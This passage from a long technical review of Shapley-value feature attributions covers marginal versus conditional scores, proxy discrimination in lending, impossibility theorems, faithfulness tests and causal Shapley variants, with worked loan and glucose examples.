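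Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, that better techniques could at least partly fix. Mohseni and colleagues are more pessimistic about malware detection, where the inputs describe different parts of one program file. They prove that if those parts are dependent, the mixed inputs cannot have the same distribution as real files. The mixed inputs are then unrepresentative, but not necessarily impossible.

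### Stand-ins for a protected trait

Income in the district example could instead be a protected trait, such as ethnicity, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. The lender does not enter the trait into the model, but 80 percent of one group live in district A. The marginal version gives the trait a score of 0 for everyone, which is correct in the sense that the trait is not an input. Yet the model adds a point for 80 percent of this group and only 20 percent of other applicants. Kumar and colleagues give redlining, in which lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods, as the classic case of an undesirable stand-in.

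The conditional version gives the trait 0.15 for a group member, just as it did for low income. It can do this because an analyst may list any recorded characteristic as a feature, even one the model never receives. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a model that used age, income, waist size and blood pressure to predict death within five years. When they added body-mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it got a share of the credit and the other features' shares fell. They suggested that the same technique could expose a model's reliance on a sensitive trait, but noted that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, could too.

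Frye and colleagues showed how the marginal version can miss such reliance. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. The average marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the conditional scores of the two networks stayed similar.

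If one of a model's inputs follows from the others, a developer can remove that input without changing anyone's output. Suppose a lender replaces district with postcode, and each postcode lies in a single district. Every applicant gets the same output as before, but the marginal score for district drops from 0.5 to 0 and postcode gets 0.5 instead. The conditional scores are the same for both models, because they are calculated only from combinations of inputs that real people have.

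These cases show that a marginal score of zero for a protected trait does not mean that the model treats the groups alike. They do not show that the conditional score reliably detects stand-ins. The 0.15 is half the difference between 0.8 and 0.5, and an auditor who has the data to calculate it can compare the groups' average outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 directly. The conditional score can also miss real use of the trait. If the model also received the trait and subtracted 3/7 of a point for belonging to the group, the conditional score for a member living in A would be 0 because the direct and indirect parts cancel, while the marginal score would be −0.21.

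*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that features can correlate with a trait, and so could stand in for it, without the model using them. The paper proposes changing the suspected stand-in and seeing whether the output changes. In the example, changing the district from A to another lowers the output from 1 to 0. This test intervenes on the model, as the marginal version does. To show that the model relies on a stand-in, we therefore need to establish both that people with the trait tend to live in A and that living in A raises the output. The conditional score doesn't separate these two relationships.

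### What the conditional version costs

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the versions a "catch-22", because the marginal version requires outputs for unrealistic inputs and the conditional version requires a great deal of extra modelling. For every possible set of kept features, the analyst has to estimate how the absent ones are distributed given the kept ones. The credit model doesn't contain this information, so errors in the estimates become errors in the explanation.

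Past data often contain too few matching people to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a person whose value for every feature is unique in the data, as might happen if a lender recorded income to the cent. Keeping any one feature then leaves only that person to average over, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all the orders in which features can be added gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. On the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten features' scores identical. Counting similar people as matches avoids this, but somebody must decide how similar they have to be, and the scores depend on that decision.

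These estimates also need a measure of uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which deals with importance across a whole dataset, reports that two software packages for the conditional version, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

Finally, the analyst must choose which features to include, and that choice can change the conditional scores. In the original district example, suppose the analyst adds each applicant's postcode, which the model doesn't use but which reveals the district. The marginal scores stay at 0.5 for district and 0 for the rest. The conditional scores become 0.2 for district, 0.2 for postcode and 0.1 for income. Mohseni and colleagues prove that when m features carry exactly the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit, including those the model ignores. They confirmed this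 on malware detectors by adding redundant features while keeping the detectors fixed. Credit for the features in use fell about as much as predicted, and the detectors' accuracy did not change. Kumar and colleagues observe that two fairness audits of the same lending model could report different numbers because only one included a duplicate feature.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues proposed a compromise, in which the choice between the two versions should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They called the marginal version "true to the model" because it credits only inputs that the model uses. The conditional version is "true to the data" because it reflects the information that features contain about one another. They supported their proposal with one test in favor of each version.

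The first test used a model trained to predict default from the records of LendingClub, a lending platform. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and as many as ten were moved to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. But this was a logistic model, which adds up separate effects on a scale called log odds. On that scale, the marginal score is exactly the amount by which the prediction drops when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore confirms that the marginal version measures what it is meant to measure. It doesn't show that real applicants could make those changes, or that nothing else would change if they did.

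The second test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then fitted a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it shared credit with genes the model had dropped. The marginal ranking also improved when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, so much of the conditional ranking's advantage came from sharing credit within a group. Sharing credit helps a biologist list candidate genes, but it cannot show which gene in the group matters.

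Frye and colleagues show more clearly what the conditional version measures. Their model used the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and calculated how much accuracy each question added on average. The original model's conditional scores closely matched these averages. A high conditional score therefore means that a feature is informative about the outcome, if the model predicts well.

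A lender that reports only "SHAP values" has not said which version it used. The documentation for SHAP's tree-model tool describes an "interventional" setting, which is the marginal version, and a "path-dependent" setting, which accounts for absent features using the number of training cases that followed each branch. Frye and colleagues found that the tree method available in 2020 gave results closer to the marginal version than to the conditional one. Sundararajan and Najmi recommended naming the version when presenting Shapley values, and Sarpong and Commey repeated the advice in 2026.

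### Which applicant needs which version

The low-income applicant in district A might ask whether the lender's model counted her income against her. The marginal scores correctly show that it did not. Because she is asking about a single input, the lender could also answer her without Shapley values, by replacing her income and running the model again. If the lender uses marginal scores, it should check that they don't come mainly from impossible combinations of inputs.

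She might instead ask whether people with low incomes do worse under this model. They do, so a marginal score of zero would falsely reassure her. The conditional score of 0.15 has the right sign, but the averages of 0.8 for low-income applicants and 0.2 for the others are a fuller answer and easier to understand.

Neither version tells her whether earning more would have got her the loan. If a better-paid job led her to move out of A, her output would fall from 1 to 0, even though income has no direct influence on it. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the marginal version can only represent direct effects, so it would still give income 0. The conditional version would give income 0.15 whether higher pay leads people to leave A or living elsewhere leads to higher pay. In the second case, a raise would not change her output. The paper's own version can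 separate these cases, but only if someone supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which.

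## Do the scores predict what the model would do if an input changed?

Often they do not. If a feature's marginal Shapley value isn't zero, changing that feature would change the model's output for some combination of the other inputs. That combination may not be the applicant's, and the value doesn't reliably give the size or even the direction of the change. The table compares the refused applicant's Shapley values in the constructed loan model with the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same.

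| Feature changed | Shapley value | Drop in risk score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High card use | 10 | 20 | 22 | Approved |
| Short history | 10 | 20 | 22 | Approved |
| Missed payment | 12 | 12 | 30 | Refused |

The missed payment has the highest Shapley value, yet it is the only one of the three features whose removal leaves the refusal in place. The drops from removing each feature match the gradient's scores, which count the 20 points from card use and history twice, once for each feature. Shapley values avoid this double counting by giving each of the two features 10 points, but that understates the effect of changing either one, which would remove all 20.

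*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a similar example with four factors that raise an applicant's log odds of default. High card use and a short history add 4 when they occur together, a past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for card use and short history, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries, so a lender that reports the top two factors would name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the card-use figure were a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

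### One score, opposite behaviour

The same problem can arise with only one feature. Suppose a risk score depends only on card use. It is 0 for anyone who uses up to 45 percent of their limit, rises by 4 points per percentage point until 55 percent, and stays at 40 above that. The reference is a group of applicants spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Their average risk score is 20, and an applicant at 50 percent also has a risk score of 20. Any method whose attribution scores must sum to the difference between her risk score and the reference average must therefore give her card use an attribution score of 0. Yet if she used 52 percent of her limit, her risk score would be 28, and a lender with a threshold of 25 would refuse her.

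Two other models give the same applicant the same attribution. One is the mirror image of the first, and the other scores everyone 20.

| Model | Output at 48% | Output at 50% | Output at 52% | Reference average | Attribution at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 12 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Falling | 28 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0 |

From the attribution alone, she cannot tell whether more card use would hurt her, help her or make no difference.

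Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the difference from the reference, as in the efficiency property.
- **Linearity:** if a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
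- **A rich class of models:** as far as the user knows, the model could behave in any of the ways in question near the case and follow straight lines further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.
- **A distant reference:** at least part of the reference lies outside the range of values the user is asking about.

Marginal Shapley values satisfy the first two assumptions, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. The proof is for features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues write that it would also work for features with more than a few distinct values, which excludes the loan model's yes-or-no inputs. They expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

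The proof keeps the model fixed near the case and alters it elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen number. In the rising model, for example, let the output continue to climb after 55 percent, from 40 to 80 at full card use. Applicants above 55 percent now average 60, so the reference average is

0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.45 × 60 = 29

and the attribution at 50 percent is 20 − 29 = −9. Nothing has changed between 45 and 55 percent. The negative number correctly places the applicant below the average risk, but anyone who concluded that more card use would lower her risk score would be wrong. A different slope above 55 percent would give a different attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because card use keeps its score when the model adds functions of other inputs.

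Attributions can differ greatly between models that behave identically near a case, and can be the same for models that behave in opposite ways. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that an adversary can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose an auditor sees only the attribution φ and has to say whether the output rises or falls with card use. Let h(φ) be the probability that the auditor answers "falls". The proof supplies a rising model and a falling model that both have the attribution φ, so the auditor answers "falls" with the same probability for each. The answer is correct for the falling model with probability h(φ) and for the rising one with probability 1 − h(φ). Hence

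lowest accuracy on rising models + lowest accuracy on falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1. No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a total higher than 1.

This result describes the worst case, so it does not mean that attributions mislead half the time on the models lenders use. An auditor who knows that a model is linear can work out its behaviour from the scores, because that knowledge rules out the altered models in the proof. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) wrongly summarises the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Shapley values have both properties, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from scores that have them.

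Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often an attribution has the wrong sign, using one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for suitable references, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of these models.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which doesn't use a reference, and the gradient always correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. In the rising model, the slope at 50 percent is 4, which correctly predicts every output up to 55 percent. But at 70 percent it predicts an output of 100, while the model's actual output is 40.

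### Testing attributions against the model itself

To test whether the same problem arises with real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit applications, and three were collections of small images. For 20 cases per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output responds unusually strongly to that feature. They found the true answers by moving the feature up or down by as much as 10 percent of its range and running the network each time.

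SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but they also failed on others. All five methods were close to guessing on images.

The results were similar when the researchers varied the size of the moves from 1 to 50 percent of the range. Testing larger moves matters because small ones could favour methods that look only at the model's behaviour nearby over SHAP, which compares the case with the whole dataset. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, so those results don't settle whether scores for larger regions predict anything.

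People do draw such conclusions from attributions. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' relative survival. A value near zero is not enough to support that conclusion, though the theorem does not prove it false.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To check whether an output depends on a feature, an auditor can draw random values for it, keep the other inputs fixed and run the model on each. If the output never depends on the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If a change shows up in a share p of the feature's range, the chance that n random values all miss it is

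(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, for example, 11 runs miss the change less than 9 percent of the time. If the model's steepness is limited, p has a minimum, because the output cannot jump to a new value and back within an arbitrarily narrow gap.

The number of model runs needed rises quickly when several features have to change together. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether an X-ray model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. Detecting a 1 percent change in the output with more than 90 percent reliability takes about 20,000 runs, and that number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A lender with a fast model could do that many runs for a handful of inputs. For hundreds of inputs, it would need a way to choose which combinations to try, and attributions may help with that.

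### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) uses two other measures, necessity and sufficiency, to test whether a highly ranked feature matters to a decision. A feature's value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the decision whatever happens to the other features. In the loan model, the missed payment scores low on both.

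| Feature | Shapley value | Does changing it alone reverse the refusal? | Refusals when it stays and the others vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card use | 10 | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| Short history | 10 | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| Missed payment | 12 | No | 1 of 4 |

The model refuses two of the eight possible kinds of applicant, which is also one in four, so keeping the missed payment makes refusal no more likely. No single feature is fully sufficient for refusal, but high card use and a short history together are.

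Mothilal and colleagues measured both properties with programs that search for counterfactual explanations (changed inputs that would have produced a different decision). For necessity, they let the programs change only one of the top three features chosen by LIME or SHAP. For sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let the programs change everything else. They tested 200 cases each from US census data, LendingClub loans and the German Credit data.

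On German Credit, with its 20 features, none of the top three reached a necessity of 50 percent, and many were below 30 percent. Changing all three together did not always reverse the decision. LendingClub has one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company assigns from credit scores and other information. LIME ranked the grade first in 98 percent of cases and SHAP in 73 percent. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to reverse the decision when the program had to find only one counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero on the census and German data, meaning the program could nearly always reverse the decision without changing the highly ranked feature.

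These percentages make top features look less important than they are. The program had to find up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and a feature's necessity was the share it found. A loan grade with seven levels has only six alternatives, so its necessity could not exceed 75 percent when the program had to find eight. On German Credit, the features outside the top three could reverse almost every decision, but that compares one feature with 17 acting together. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings did contain some information about what would happen if an input changed. Still, the results show that a top rank is weak evidence that the decision depended on that feature.

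A small example in the paper's supplement avoids these measurement problems. A model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 alone changes the output to 0. With the median case as the reference, SHAP gave x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. With the full training data as the reference, the scores were 0.69 and 0.28. The main experiments used the median reference for speed, which may have made SHAP look worse.

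### Why tests of faithfulness can conflict

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a given input. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure it, and Shanklin and colleagues compare three that can give opposite results.

Infidelity treats the scores as predictions. For a set of changes I to the inputs, it is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual drops in the output:

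infidelity = E[(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

The other two measures apply to a set R of features that the explanation names as important:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

An explanation is better if its infidelity and sufficiency are low and its comprehensiveness is high. Sufficiency here measures how much of the model's score is lost without the other features, whereas Mothilal and colleagues use the term for a measure that concerns the decision.

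On the loan model, consider one explanation that names only the missed payment and another that names only high card use.

| Explanation names | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 42 − 22 = 20 | 42 − 30 = 12 |
| High card use | 42 − 10 = 32 | 42 − 22 = 20 |

The missed payment ranks higher on sufficiency because it adds points on its own, while high card use adds nothing unless the history is short. High card use ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it takes away more points.

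Infidelity can rank the same two sets of scores in opposite orders, depending on which inputs the test changes. When the test changes one input at a time, the gradient's scores of 20, 20 and 12 predict every drop exactly, while the Shapley values of 10, 10 and 12 have an infidelity of 67. The ranking reverses when the test changes all three inputs at once, because the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 32 and the gradient predicts 52, which gives it an infidelity of 400.

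Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can disagree on a single case. Their model has four features and gives the case a score of 20. They compare three sets of attributions, using the two highest-scoring features from each set to test sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
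|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The second explanation ranks above the third on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness. The first ranks last on both measures, even though it perfectly predicts the effect of any single change. The model is an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

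Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who demands a faithful explanation must also specify what the explanation is meant to show. A list of scores might be meant to predict the effect of changing each feature, rank the features, or select a few important ones. A developer who reports that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" should therefore report which inputs the test changed and what counted as success.

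### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

Users are sometimes reassured when several attribution methods pick the same features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether this agreement should reassure them. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, into 32,768 features. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a film review is positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input to score how much 116 of the features contributed to the probe's output.

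The three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then increased each internal feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The attributions matched the size of these effects only weakly, with correlations of about 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. Correlations for the direction of the effects ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

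The experiment tests SHAP indirectly, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2 itself. The probe may rely on an internal feature that has little effect on GPT-2's next word, in which case SHAP could describe the probe correctly and still fail the test.

Averaging probably also contributed to the poor result for direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's positive and negative scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean value in those sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference depends largely on chance. The linear probe's raw weights matched the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41. When the researchers scored sentences separately, SHAP's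 match with direction improved only to about 0.1.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scored the internal features that had changed above the others in 79 percent of comparisons. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it did so in 52 percent, where chance is 50. The study covers one small model and one task, so the exact figures may not carry over to credit models. But it shows that methods can agree with one another without predicting what an intervention will do. The methods share much of their mathematics, so they can have the same weaknesses.

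### What a share is good for

Defenders of attribution can reply that a score gives a feature's share of the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and was never meant to predict the effect of changing an input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes attribution methods as dividing a prediction among its features "instead of constructing alternative inputs". *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) likewise treats counterfactual explanations as answering a different question, and notes that SHAP compares a prediction with a background group.

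This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, and shares can reveal something that single changes miss. Suppose the loan model adds its 20 points if an applicant has either high card use or a short history, and she has both. Changing either one alone leaves her score at 42 because the other still triggers the penalty, so neither appears to matter. The Shapley values are still 10 each, which correctly credits the two features with 20 points between them. Shanklin and colleagues use a case like this to argue that the effects of single changes cannot simply replace shares when lenders choose reasons.

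But if, as this reply accepts, a share does not predict what the model would do if an input changed, a lender cannot use it as evidence that the refusal depended on the missed payment, which is the claim many readers care about.

Some researchers have tried to combine feature attributions with counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactual cases as the reference for Shapley values. In the original loan model, either lower card use or a longer history is enough to reverse the refusal. With these two approved cases as the reference, the Shapley values are 10 for card use, 10 for history and 0 for the missed payment, which now correctly comes last. The scores are also proportional to how often each feature changes in the counterfactuals. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023)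 proves that the two measures are equivalent under certain conditions. Even so, a reader cannot tell from the 10 for card use that changing it alone would remove 20 points. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* adds that users need to know in which direction to change each feature.

### Checking a claimed influence

Anyone who can run the model can check a claim such as "the missed payment led to the refusal" without settling which attribution method is best:

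1. Write down the output, the feature and the replacement value. "Led to the refusal" is a claim about the decision, while "raised the risk score" is a claim about the score.
2. Replace that value, keep the other inputs the same and run the model again. Record both the score and the decision.
3. If the feature is a number, repeat this for several values above and below the original. One replacement can miss a threshold or a change of direction.
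4. If little changes, replace the feature together with each of the other main features in turn. This can uncover an either-or rule like the one above.
5. Discard impossible combinations. If the software calculates one input from another, recalculate it after each change.
6. Report the inputs tried and the outputs they gave, along with any attribution score.

One run of the model with the missed payment changed is enough to show that it raised the refused applicant's score but did not decide the outcome. Such results describe how the model responds to altered inputs, not what would happen if she changed her circumstances.

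## Do the scores show what causes default or disease?

The scores alone don't show what causes default or disease. Models are trained to predict accurately, and a feature can improve accuracy without causing the outcome. It may be an effect of the outcome, as a high glucose reading is an effect of diabetes. It may indicate a cause, as a missed payment can indicate a lost wage. Or it may have no connection with the outcome and help only because it corrects another measurement, in which case its score can suggest a protective effect that doesn't exist.

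### A meal that seems to protect against disease

Suppose a clinic uses a glucose reading to estimate how severe a patient's disease is. It expresses every quantity as a difference from the average, so each one averages zero. The reading has two parts:

reading = disease level + meal effect

The meal effect is how much a recent meal raised the reading. The meal has no effect on the disease. If the clinic records both the reading and the meal effect, the best predictor is

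predicted disease level = reading − meal effect

which is exactly right for every patient. One patient has a reading of 3 and a meal effect of 2, so her predicted disease level is 1. Compared with the average patient, her marginal Shapley values are +3 for the reading and −2 for the meal. Anyone who takes the −2 as a finding about disease would conclude that eating protects against it.

The −2 is correct as a statement about the model. If the clinic changed the meal effect to 0 in her record and left the reading at 3, the prediction would rise to 3. But if she had actually skipped the meal, her reading would have been 1, and neither the prediction nor her disease level would have changed from 1.

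Statisticians call a variable like the meal a suppressor, because it helps remove noise from another variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that published definitions of the term partly contradict one another, and define it through a causal graph instead. In this example, the graph has arrows from the disease and the meal to the reading. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a collider. Its causes can be unrelated in the population but associated among people who share the same value of the collider. This association is called collider bias. Among patients with a reading of 3, a larger meal effect always goes with a lower disease level, because the two must add up to 3.

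The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a lender records each applicant's card balance and how much of it is work travel that an employer will repay. The travel doesn't affect default, but the balance predicts default better once the model subtracts the travel. Travel then lowers the predicted risk, so a reader of the scores might conclude that work travel prevents default.

Martin and Haufe simulated a more realistic version of the meal example, in which 15 percent of patients have diabetes and

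glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates at breakfast + 40 if diabetic + noise

Breakfast has no bearing on who is diabetic. The conditional Shapley values nevertheless linked larger breakfasts to a lower probability of diabetes.

In their second simulation, collider bias made a cause of diabetes appear to lower the risk. The features were glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body-mass index (BMI), and a high BMI raised the risk. Comparing people by BMI alone showed the expected positive association, but that comparison had only a third of the weight in BMI's Shapley value. The rest of the weight went to comparisons among people with the same glucose, the same average blood sugar or both, and the total for a high BMI was negative.

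### What a causal graph adds

Several research groups have built a causal graph into the Shapley calculation. Their versions measure different things, as the constructed patient shows. The values in the table hold if disease level and meal effect follow bell curves of equal width. The last row shows do-Shapley, a method by Jung and colleagues that Martin and Haufe compare with their own.

| Version | Reading | Meal | Sum |
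|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heskes and colleagues calculate v(S) for their causal Shapley values by intervening on the real features rather than on the model's inputs, so changing one feature can change others. Setting the meal effect to 2 therefore also raises the reading by 2, and the average prediction stays at 0. Setting the reading to 3 leaves the meal effect at its average of 0, so the prediction becomes 3. Setting both makes it 1. The meal effect therefore adds 0 if it is set first and −2 if it is set second, so its score is the average, −1. The method can also split this score into a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +1 through the reading.

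Causal Shapley values measure how a feature affects the model's output, including through other features. They don't measure what causes the disease, so the meal can still look protective. Martin and Haufe found the same incorrect negative sign when they applied these values to their breakfast simulation.

Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values, their method, on a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, two days with temperatures of about 13 degrees Celsius and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values gave almost the same explanation for both days, crediting mainly temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, because season affects temperature, and so distinguished a mild December day from a cool October one. That explanation seems more natural, but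 the comparison has no known correct answer, and the researchers left it to later studies to test whether users agree.

cc-Shapley concerns the outcome Y rather than the model's output. For a feature j and a set S of other features, it calculates

E[Y | x_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and averages the results with the usual Shapley weights. It observes the feature it is scoring but sets the other features by intervention. If somebody sets the reading from outside, the reading no longer carries any information about the disease, so knowing the meal adds nothing and the meal scores 0. The meal still helps to interpret the reading, and the reading gets the credit for that. A drawback is that the scores no longer have to sum to the prediction, as the 1.25 in the table shows.

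A high cc-Shapley score doesn't mean a feature is a cause either. The glucose reading scores 1.25 although it is an effect of the disease. do-Shapley gives 0 to both features because it sets every feature by intervention, and neither the reading nor the meal causes disease. That is the right answer for a patient asking what made her ill, but it doesn't show a doctor how the model reached its prediction.

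Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each. They measured how much the apparent importance of one feature changed when they took a second into account. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance a great deal, while intervening on it did not. An algorithm inferred the graphs from the data alone, but the data were linear and had the kind of noise the algorithm requires.

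They also used real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph and predicted the level of one from the other seven. A protein called PKC had a slight positive association with the target on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, and cc-Shapley restored the positive sign. This shows that cc-Shapley stays closer to single-feature associations, as intended, but not that raising PKC would raise the target.

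### A method that learns the graph from data

Most analysts do not have a causal graph. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate one with the PC algorithm. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link when statistical tests indicate that the pair is independent given some of the other variables. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each remaining link. The method then multiplies each feature's score by that feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the scores so that they still sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction.

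One test used 1,000 simulated people whose lung-cancer risk depended on smoking and stress. Smoking and stress also made people drink more coffee, which had no effect on cancer. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. The researchers took 5.22 as the correct score for smoking. Causal SHAP gave 5.35, and KernelSHAP gave 3.24.

The 1.95 that Ng and colleagues call a misattribution may describe the model accurately. The best possible predictor would ignore coffee, since smoking and stress contain all the useful information, but a trained model may still use it because it is so closely correlated with both. The "correct" scores also came from running SHAP without the coffee feature, so they don't describe the model that used it. An auditor who saw only the 0 would not learn that changing the coffee entry could change a patient's predicted risk.

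On real data, Causal SHAP's gains over KernelSHAP were too small to show that it ranks features better. On a dataset about irritable bowel syndrome, the researchers added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Causal SHAP's ranking reached 0.859 and KernelSHAP's 0.855, but results varied by more than 0.02 between runs. On colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.627 and 0.626. A ranking can also score well on this test by putting predictive features first, whether or not they cause the disease.

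### What happens when the graph is wrong

A wrong arrow in the causal graph can change the scores without leaving any sign of the error. In the earlier example of a model that uses only district, the causal Shapley value for income is 0.15 if low income leads people to live in district A. The value is 0 if living in A lowers people's income, or if a third factor affects both. The data and the model are identical in all three cases, and the scores for income and district always sum to 0.5. Heskes and colleagues make the same point with four causal structures that produce the same averages and correlations but different explanations.

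If an analyst using cc-Shapley wrongly draws the glucose reading and the meal as causes of the disease, intervening on either feature is equivalent to observing it, so the scores become the conditional ones. The meal gets −0.25 again, but the score now appears to be backed by a causal method.

Causal SHAP gives a true cause a score of 0 if the algorithm misses every path from it to the outcome, and rescaling then spreads its credit over the other features. The method also can't score the constructed patient. Neither of her features causes the disease, so each one's share of the total causal effect would be zero divided by zero.

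The graphs are hard to check. Ng and colleagues use the PC algorithm on the assumption that no hidden variable affects the data, and Martin and Haufe assume there are no hidden common causes. Causal Shapley values require only a rough causal order and a judgement about whether features at the same level share a hidden cause or affect one another. The main experiments in the three papers used graphs that were known, learned from data or plausible to the researchers, so they don't measure how much harm a wrong graph does.

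Some errors remain even when the causal graph is correct. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. Ordinary SHAP failed four of the paper's seven requirements. In three of these failures, it gave an effect credit for its own direct or indirect cause, much as the glucose reading gets credit for the disease. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues corrected one of those three. Like ordinary SHAP, they also failed to rank the direct cause above the indirect one, but that requirement is more debatable, because someone who wants to prevent Y may care more about X, where the chain starts.

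Causes in general can also differ from the cause in one person's case. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine a bank that looks at credit scores only for men and rejects all women. Alice has bad credit, but the bank never checked it, so her gender explains the refusal. They then add some chance to the bank's behaviour:

| Applicant | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0% approved | 18% approved |
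| Man | 4.5% approved | 90% approved |

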